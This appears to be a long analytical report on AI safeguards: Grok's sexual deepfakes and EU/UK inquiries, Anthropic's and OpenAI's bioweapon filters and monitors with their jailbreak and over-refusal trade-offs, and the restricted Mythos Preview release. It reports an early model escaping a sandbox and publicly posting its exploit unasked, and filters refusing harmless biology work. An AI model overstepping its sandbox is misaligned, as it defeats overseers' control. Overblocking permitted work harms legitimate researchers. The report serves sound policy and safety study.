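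MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that predictability matters in law, and that sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) are "not an obscure or unpredictable edge case" for image generators. It cites an estimate that over 95% of deepfakes online are pornographic and that almost all the victims are female. The figure comes from a commercial home-security website and may be unreliable, but the general pattern is well known.

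In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked US regulators to investigate xAI's own image and video generator, Grok Imagine, over its "spicy" mode for sexual content. Sexual images of imaginary adults are mostly legal, but a company that offers them should expect some customers to want similar images of real people, such as a colleague or a former girlfriend.

In September the European Commission sent X questions about Grok, including some about antisemitic content Grok had posted that summer, according to IT-Online, a South African technology site. This was a weaker warning because antisemitic text is a different problem from sexual images, but it gave X a recent example of Grok publishing harmful material before anyone stopped it.

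When OpenAI launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it barred users from uploading pictures with realistic faces. It lifted the ban that September after strengthening its filters. When Reuters tried the same or nearly the same requests on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of them refused. This suggests that xAI could have prevented much of the misuse with safeguards that existed at the time.

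xAI may have had very few people to think about any of this. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. She compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. A small team can still foresee obvious misuse, but it would struggle to test safeguards thoroughly or respond quickly when they failed.

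### Safeguards and their costs

Under its new ban on AI systems that make such images, the EU expects providers to have safeguards such as "safe prompt design or abuse detection", according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The table gives rough judgements about the options X had in December 2025, including the two it adopted in January.

| Safeguard | What it would limit | Cost in openness or ease of use |
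| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse to sexualise anyone in an uploaded photo | Most of the misuse | Refusals for swimwear shops, some artists and adults editing pictures of themselves |
| Let people edit only photos from their own accounts | Casual abuse of strangers' posts | No joke edits of a politician's photo |
| Check each finished image before showing it | Images that the first filter missed | Slower replies and higher computing costs |
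| Show the result only to the person who asked | Public humiliation | Less fun for people who share harmless edits |
| Limit the editor to paying subscribers | Anonymous and impulsive use | No harmless edits for anyone who doesn't pay |
| Block sexualised images in certain countries | Use in places where the law forbids it | Little for users elsewhere |

Blocking by country causes X's users little inconvenience, but it depends on the location of the person editing a photo rather than the person in it. A British rule doesn't protect a woman in London if the man who edits her photograph lives in a country without one. A filter that refuses to sexualise any uploaded photo protects her wherever he lives.

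X would have found it hard to defend a lenient filter by arguing that harmful requests are rare. Suppose one in ten of the 4.6 million images was harmful, and X had used a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. The filter would have stopped about 437,000 harmful images and about 83,000 harmless ones, so roughly one block in six would have been a mistake. If only one request in 1,000 had been harmful, about 19 in 20 blocks would have been mistakes.

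The 2% figure may be optimistic, because a filter can't detect whether the person in a photo has consented to the edit. A fashion model's photo of herself in a bikini looks the same whether she or a stalker uploads it, so a developer has to allow both requests or refuse both. Refusing both seems much better, because the model loses only a minor convenience and can use other software, while the stalker's victim can't undo the publication of a fake nude.

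X could also have delayed the image editor. Two weeks of red teaming before Christmas would probably have exposed the problem, since the Reuters reporters found it with fewer than 100 requests. X would have gone without a popular feature for two weeks over the holidays.

### X's argument about users and free expression

Musk argued that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and refuses to make anything illegal, apart from occasional failures when users deliberately trick it. He added in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. This denial is narrower than the accusation because it covers only naked images. In the UK, for example, the media regulator Ofcom (2026) explains that possessing an intimate image of someone under 18 is illegal even if a computer made it, and an image can be intimate without full nudity.

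The people who asked for these images bear responsibility, and X was right to threaten them with consequences. In the UK, sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been unlawful to create or request one without consent. But users are punished afterwards and one case at a time, and many are anonymous or live abroad, whereas X could change the editor for everyone at once. Holding users responsible resembles Tesla's defence that the driver was to blame, and the Florida jury divided the blame between the driver and Tesla.

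Musk also accused the UK government of looking for an excuse for censorship. Censorship is a real concern, because a clumsy filter could block satire of politicians, and blocking X entirely would silence a lot of lawful speech. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but it says the law sets a high bar for this and that it is unlikely to do so routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression.

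The concern is much weaker for the editor. Users who can't sexualise a stranger's photograph can still criticise or mock her in words. NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that Ofcom also says platforms can protect people in the UK without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the content. X's own limits by country are an example. Women who fear that strangers will undress them in their pictures may stop posting them, which is also a loss of expression.

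### The duty to assess risk before launch

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks from their services and "related systems" every year, and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content, violence against women, and harm to minors. Each assessment must be specific to the service, and the platform must then reduce the risks it finds. This duty resembles the AI Act's risk process, but it falls on the platform rather than the AI's developer.

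The European Commission opened a case against X on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent it a report on those risks before deployment. A senior official told reporters there were grounds to believe X had made no such assessment, according to Jones. heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* states as fact that X made none, but the Commission has not reached that conclusion. The suspicion is still credible, because X had to send any such report to the Commission and officials would presumably know if one had arrived.

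Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. This suggests that X considered Grok outside the service it had to assess, perhaps because another company makes it, though it doesn't rule out a separate report. For a forthcoming study, Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Article 34 would cover it in either case.

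X could also argue that the editor was a small addition to a chatbot its users already had, and so was not "likely to have a critical impact". The test depends on what X could have predicted before launch, so the later scandal doesn't settle the question. But many undressing apps already existed, and Grok's account published the edited images, so X would have needed a good reason to expect a small effect.

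An assessment made on time might still have been inadequate. In one of its reports, X describes child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle also criticises the reports for treating the protection of minors mainly as keeping children off the platform or away from adult content. That approach would not cover a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else has posted there.

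The Commission has rejected vague assessments from other companies. It found that the shopping site Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of studying its own service, according to Sarah K's post for CCDH, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). The Commission also preliminarily called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". By the same standard, X would have had to examine what its own editor could do and who would see the results, not just include a general paragraph about deepfakes.

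### The inquiries in December 2026

None of the authorities in this table appears to have ruled yet on whether X or xAI broke the law over the images.

| Authority | What it is investigating | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Open since 26 January, with no preliminary findings announced |
| Ofcom | Whether X met its duties on illegal content | Narrowed on 14 October, with no provisional decision |
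| ICO (UK) | Whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and had adequate safeguards | Opened on 3 February, with no outcome announced |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Grok's sexual images of real people | Opened in February, with no outcome announced |

The Commission could have imposed temporary measures in January. Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) quotes the Commission's warning that it might do so "in the absence of meaningful adjustments". heise reports that the Commission saw no immediate need, because X had repeatedly tried to fix its filters.

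The next formal step would be preliminary findings, which may take a long time and which X could answer in writing. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced such findings on 3 December in a case about scam advertisements opened in April 2024. At the same pace, the X case would reach this stage in the summer of 2028. A final decision against X could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

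In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA in a separate case over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposed remedies in that case, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

Ofcom moved sooner, contacting X on 5 January and opening an investigation a week later under the UK's Online Safety Act. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The most concrete problem Ofcom has reported so far is that accounts without age verification could see pornography on X in certain circumstances, which has little to do with the image editor. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside that part of the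 case without deciding whether X had broken the law, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It plans to publish another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom can't investigate whether Grok's separate app creates illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other or find through a search, which usually excludes an image that a chatbot makes for one person. The ICO's inquiry partly fills this gap because it covers both X and xAI, and both the development and use of Grok. Data protection law applies because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, wherever the editing takes place.

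In a separate matter from the images, Ireland's regulator also asked X in November to stop training AI on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

The most serious claims are still allegations that no court appears to have tested at trial. Vergnolle reports that plaintiffs in the United States accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". In France, authorities have reportedly searched X's Paris office, and prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value.

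Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed the AI Act's new ban when it could enforce the DSA more vigorously. Enforcing the DSA would probably have helped more in December 2025, because an honest risk assessment before launch could have prevented the harm on X. But the DSA case concerns Grok's integration into X, so it doesn't cover images that someone makes in the separate app and sends around a school by private message. The ban applies to the AI system itself, so it can cover images made on X or in the app.

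## Filters that block help with biological weapons

X could see within days what people were doing with Grok's image editor. A biological attack planned with a chatbot's help would be far rarer, and the developer might learn of it only after people had fallen ill. Developers therefore have to choose safeguards based on what a model might be able to do. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each decided that a new model might help a novice make a biological weapon, and added filters before releasing it.

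### The decisions of May and July 2025

Anthropic acted first, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy requires stricter protection for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help, but "could not rule out the need" for the protections.

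The best evidence came from a planning trial described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave the Claude group's plans much higher scores and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. Within a year, Claude also went from scoring below leading experts on a virology troubleshooting test to comfortably beating them.

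Making a weapon takes much more than a good plan. In a 2024 laboratory pilot, Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped people carry out basic procedures. But the pilot had only eight participants, and even those with just the internet did well, so it was unlikely to detect a benefit.

OpenAI made its decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and use software. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) concedes that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to that threshold, and that a series of small improvements could cross it without any one looking alarming. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four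 correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the gap.

OpenAI also gave hour-long quizzes on producing dangerous agents to people with scientific training outside biology. On abrin, a plant toxin, those using ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5%, compared with 44.7% for those without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9%, compared with 37.8%. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. It could still have had a moderate effect, since the abrin scores are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. The version of the product used in the quizzes also seems to have had its safeguards on, so the results are weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

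OpenAI made the same precautionary decision for GPT-5. *Risky Business*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises the company for acting without definitive evidence.

Later evidence suggests that both companies were early. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) revisited a 2025 study in which language models failed to help novices with laboratory work. They found that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, and that the models of 2026 are more accurate. By September 2026 Anthropic no longer relied on "could not rule out". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judges that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

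### From a threat model to a list of rules

Experts told both companies that making a biological weapon takes many steps over a long period, so a malicious user would need a model's help again and again. Anthropic explains that its filters are therefore mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. The filters aren't meant to stop someone from learning a single, widely available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, although they often do.

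OpenAI's threat model led it to sort biological content into three classes.

| Class | Example | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaponisation | Help with avoiding the checks on DNA orders | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Detailed help with modifying a virus, even for a vaccine | Give no detailed, practical help |
| Low-risk dual use | A general explanation of how vaccines work | Answer |

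Anthropic similarly divides uses into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but are relevant to its threat models. The third group causes most of the difficulty because it includes much of the work of developing vaccines and medicines.

### How a filter learns from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explained how Anthropic trains its filters. The "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary English. The version for chemical weapons allows a model to explain school chemistry, for example, and forbids it to help people purify restricted chemicals. Training then has four steps:

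1. A language model without safety training writes large numbers of requests and answers that fit the rules, both allowed and forbidden.
2. Software translates and rephrases these examples and adds known methods of disguise, so that the filter learns to recognise a dangerous request in an unfamiliar form.
3. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations. They got these from contractors instead of using customers' chats, which protects privacy but may make the examples less like real traffic.
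4. They train a smaller or similar-sized language model on all of this to score how dangerous a piece of text is.

The team can train the filter without real examples of people trying to make weapons, which are rare. When the threat changes, the team can rewrite the rules and retrain the filter.

The list of allowed content mattered as much as the list of forbidden content. Including the allowed list improved the filter's resistance to attacks by more than 40%. The researchers capped the false positive rate and then chose the threshold that caught the most attacks, so a filter that flags school chemistry as weapons chemistry needs a very lenient threshold to stay under the cap and misses more attacks.

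A filter that checks the request can stop a dangerous question before the model starts work, and one that checks the answer can catch harmful text produced by a well-disguised question. Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so the filter scores each new piece of text and can cut the answer off partway, though the user will already have seen the text before that point. In a sample of attacks from human testers, 14% succeeded against a model with only its own safety training, 2% when a filter also checked the request, and 0.5% when filters checked both the request and the answer.

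### What the first filters cost

Sharma and colleagues' main results come from two filters. The first was a prototype, which about 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of all traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold a product with it.

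The second filter covered only chemical weapons. The model refused more than 95% of automated test attacks with this filter and 14% without it. The filter raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. This made it much more practical to use, but human testers hadn't spent thousands of hours attacking this version. A filter trained with the improved method on the prototype's broader rules wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

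The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. It is also an average over people who mostly weren't asking about chemistry.

| Harmless material | Share the filter blocked |
| --- | --- |
| Chemistry questions from a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4%, on top of the model's own refusals |
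| Expert-level chemistry questions | 26% |

The filter might therefore block a professional chemist dozens of times as often as the average user. Larger filters cost more to run, but they generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that part of the problem was that the filter interpreted chemistry poorly.

### A cheap check followed by a careful one

Attackers could get past the first filters by disguising dangerous material so that the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. To address this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a filter that reads the answer together with the request. The new filter was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read everything.

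The team then cut the cost by checking in two stages. The first check is a "probe", a simple formula that takes the model's own internal calculations as it writes and turns them into a danger score. The model has to do those calculations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. If the score is high, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. (Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a similar two-stage check on an agent's actions.)

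In a December 2025 trial, the researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anyone. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second check, and the system would have refused about 500. Customers wouldn't accept a filter that refused all 55,000, but they don't notice when an exchange is checked again.

| System | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Share of real traffic refused |
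| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old filters on request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is very large, but the reduction in refusals is smaller than the paper suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their version of the old filters refused 0.073% on the same measure, so the real reduction is about a third. The final system also refuses about 40% more requests than the two-stage system before it. Accepting 140 more refusals per million requests is probably worthwhile for a filter that needs an eighth of the computing. The paper calls the result the "best trade-off" but doesn't explain why less computing was chosen over fewer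 refusals.

The gain in security is also uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the old filters' rate, they would have found about four on average, but they would still have had about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none.

### OpenAI's figures for its own monitors

OpenAI also uses two stages. A fast filter checks whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model classifies the text under the company's biological rules and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI reports each monitor's recall (the share of relevant cases it catches) and precision (the share of cases it flags that are relevant).

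| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic filter | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The reasoning monitor missed about 16% of the dangerous cases in its test, and about 35% of its alarms were false. OpenAI built the test from difficult material, including borderline questions and attacks that had beaten an earlier version, so the monitor probably misses a smaller share of dangerous cases in everyday use. But a larger share of its alarms could be false there, because dangerous requests are much rarer than in the test.

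Readers can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI's monitors are better than Anthropic's filters, because Anthropic reports what share of all traffic its system refuses, while OpenAI reports what share of alarms are correct on a hard test. To compare them, readers would need to know how often each system flags harmless material and how often it misses harmful material, with both systems tested on the same material.

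OpenAI set its monitors to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, "even at a cost of reduced precision", and warns that they will sometimes block safe uses. During testing, biologists the company had hired to attack the agent reported 25 cases in which it seemed needlessly cautious. The system card doesn't give results for any other threshold, so readers can't tell how much usefulness the company gave up for each extra dangerous exchange it caught.

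### A small refusal rate over ten million questions

A biology filter that refuses a small share of all requests can still refuse a much larger share of biology questions. Suppose a service receives 500 million requests a month, of which 10 million are about biology, and its filter refuses 0.05% of the total, or 250,000 requests. If all of those are biology questions, the filter refuses 2.5% of biology questions, which is 50 times the overall rate.

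Few of the people such a filter blocks will be dangerous. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, and couldn't be certain that any of the people involved intended harm. Suppose all 35 were dangerous and each involved 200 requests, for a total of 7,000 requests a month. The table compares a narrow filter that catches 95% of those requests with a broad one that catches 99% by also blocking 90% of harmless biology questions. Apart from the 35 efforts and the 0.05%, the numbers are invented.

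| | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous requests stopped | 6,650 | 6,930 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 350 | 70 |
| Harmless questions blocked | 243,000 | 8,994,000 |
| Harmless questions blocked for each dangerous request stopped | 37 | 1,300 |

Under the threshold formula, the narrow filter is better than no filter if missing a dangerous request is more than 37 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which almost anyone would accept for biological weapons. The broad filter stops only 280 more dangerous requests than the narrow filter does and blocks about 8.75 million more harmless ones, so it is better than the narrow filter only if a miss is more than about 31,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless request.

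Even that may be defensible. If a wrong block costs a user $1 of wasted time and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the broad filter is worthwhile as long as each missed request raises the chance of a pandemic by more than about 1 in 320 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so developers could use the formula to justify almost any threshold for a catastrophic risk.

Two considerations favour the narrow filter. Some of the people it misses could get the same help from another company's model, so the formula overestimates the benefit of stopping them. A wrong block can also cost far more than $1 if it delays research on a treatment.

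### Fable 5 and the biologists it blocked

In June 2026 Anthropic chose something close to the broad filter when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later described the model as launching with "almost all biology queries blocked". A less capable Claude model answered the requests that set off the filter, so users who were wrongly blocked lost less than they would have with a flat refusal. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that the model's safeguards for all subjects combined were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

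Anthropic's explanation is an unusually clear public record of a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The company could have delayed the model for weeks or months to improve the filter. It released the model sooner, knowing this would frustrate biologists, because most customers use it for other subjects and misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained about the filter stopping harmless requests, sometimes mid-task, and that the over-blocking became a running joke. Anthropic may also have lost business because of it. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June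 that its safeguards started out more conservative and that it was working to improve them over time.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very likely harmless.

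A more lenient threshold would also reduce blocking, so the 85% reduction doesn't prove that the filter got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't seem to have published how many dangerous requests the old and new versions miss. Fable 5.1, the model that followed in September, has the same biology safeguards.

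Complaints continued after the update, this time about another Claude model. Researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a common chemical treatment removes human cells from clinical samples, making microbial DNA easier to find (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick, an expert in the method, scored Opus 5 at 75% and the best two open-weight models at 85%. One of those two answers cost about five cents.

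This was one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence about which model is best, but better evidence that filters can drive biologists to other products. Constantinides and Quick also found Claude's filters erratic. In a single week, an Opus model refused basic questions about DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Erratic filters are especially disruptive for researchers, because they can't plan a long task around a tool that may stop halfway.

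The open-weight models answered a harmless question and might have refused a dangerous one, so their answers don't show that Claude's filters are pointless. But people can run open-weight models on their own computers without the developer's outside filters, so Anthropic's filters will give less protection as those models improve.

### Exemptions for vetted researchers

Both companies' approach is to relax the filter for professional biologists after checking who they are. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, an organisation could get an exemption if it already had a relationship with the company, proved it was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. Anthropic continued to monitor exempt users and could switch the filters back on. In July 2025, OpenAI planned a similar programme that would give trusted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use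 questions but still block help with weapons.

Anthropic has since expanded its scheme. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research to apply for Mythos through its Life Sciences Verification Program. (Anthropic also restricts Mythos because of its hacking abilities.)

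Exemptions can reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the filter's threshold cannot do. A virologist with an exemption gets her answer, and the filter can remain strict for everyone else. But exemptions require paperwork and some loss of privacy, and they probably favor large institutions over students and small laboratories, who will find it harder to prove that they are legitimate.

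Vetting also works badly if it checks only a person's profession. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 gave five examples of worrying biological research by working scientists, some of whom had evaded the company's regional restrictions. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked such work voluntarily and that the law did not require it to.

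## Claude Mythos Preview and the decision to restrict access

For biology, Anthropic put filters on its models and made exceptions for vetted researchers. For hacking, it restricted access to the model itself. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and let them ask about hacking without a filter. This is a rare public case of a developer delaying wider release to limit misuse.

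### What Anthropic reported in April

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about yet. On 7 April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

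The oldest flaw they described was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It combined two mistakes. OpenBSD didn't check where a range of received data began, which was normally harmless. But if an attacker sent a starting number about two billion away from the real one, the arithmetic overflowed and the system treated the number as both too low and too high. It then tried to write to a memory location that didn't exist, and the machine crashed. About a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

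The biggest change was in the ability to write exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Almost every successful run in the system card's version of the test used the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits weren't 181 different ways to break into Firefox. Anthropic had also removed some of the browser's defences for the test.

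People without expertise could use these skills too. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. This anecdote is much weaker evidence than an uplift trial, but it describes the misuse a developer should worry about most.

In outside tests, an early version completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, though the network had no active defences. It failed to take over a simulated industrial network. The UK government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute also found that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive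 capabilities and limits*.

### Why a filter was a poor fit

When Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws, their instructions amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." An attacker could type the same request, and having a program's code doesn't show that a user is responsible for it, because much important software is open source and anyone can read it.

A filter that allowed searches for flaws but blocked exploits would also hinder defenders, who need working exploits to prove that suspected flaws are real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review of the public evidence, suggests that the model's skill at writing exploits partly explains why its reports contained few false alarms. Without that skill, maintainers would have more suspected flaws to check by hand.

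Anthropic sorted risky requests into three classes. It monitored all of them but blocked none for its partners.

| Class | Example | Plan in April for models on general release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Writing a computer worm | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Searching for flaws | No stated plan to block |

A developer that restricts access decides which customers to trust instead of which requests to answer. This works only if the vetting is reliable. A dishonest employee at a partner, or someone who stole an employee's password, would get a powerful hacking tool with no filter, and monitoring would be the only safeguard left.

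### Project Glasswing and the alternatives

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work.

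The company had other options in April. The costs below are rough judgements.

| Option | Main cost |
| --- | --- |
| Release to everyone without a cyber filter | Attackers get the model while most of the flaws it can find are still open |
| Release to everyone with a strict filter | Defenders lose the help they most need, and the filter may fail |
| Release to selected defenders | Other customers wait, including small software projects |
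| Release to nobody until the filters are good | Flaws stay hidden for longer while rivals catch up |
| Release a filtered version to everyone and an unfiltered one to selected defenders | The filter may fail, and it blocks honest security work outside the programme |

Anthropic chose the third option in April and the last one in June. The case for the third was strong at the time, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Releasing the model to everyone would have let attackers use it to search for the rest.

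### How the system card justifies the decision

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling generally. The card is long but explains the release decision in only a few sentences. Anthropic wrote that the model could find and exploit zero-days by itself and that the same skills would help attackers, so it gave the model to a small number of partners "to prioritize its use for cyber ...". Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were more specific in May, writing in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into partial exploits and then combine these into a complete attack.

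The card is strong on measurements, which let readers check how dangerous the model looked, but weak on the other parts of a useful trade-off record. Its sections on the release decision and on cybersecurity don't compare the restriction with alternatives such as a filtered release, and they don't set a review date or a test that would show when the restriction could end. Readers therefore can't check whether nine weeks of restricted access was a better choice than nine months.

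Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the card. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI that pursues harmful aims of its own, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The card covers hacking in a separate chapter.

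Most cyberattacks are much less serious than the catastrophes the policy covers, but that probably doesn't explain why it leaves them out. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic uses a second definition of catastrophic risk that includes a single incident causing $1 billion in damage, which a large cyberattack could easily do. It seems more likely that the policy had a gap and that the company's managers used their judgement to fill it. They probably judged well, but outsiders can't hold a company to a judgement as they can to a written rule, and the managers could have reversed their decision the following week without breaking the policy.

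The card also describes a danger from the model itself. Testers told an early version to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computer, and send a message to a researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on obscure but public websites without being asked. Before letting staff use the model widely in February, Anthropic had held its first 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour. The risk of customers using the model for hacking was still the main reason for restricting access.

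### The charge of publicity

When a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, it also advertises the product. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, urged security architects to look past the marketing, though the article appeared on the website of an Airbus consultancy that sells security advice. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) put the card at 244 pages and called it fascinating "whatever the truth of this claim" about hacking. Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* notes that OpenAI made a similar decision in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model, and that many people criticised this as overcautious.

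Epoch AI tested the charge by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some early comparisons had shown the two models as equal, partly because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

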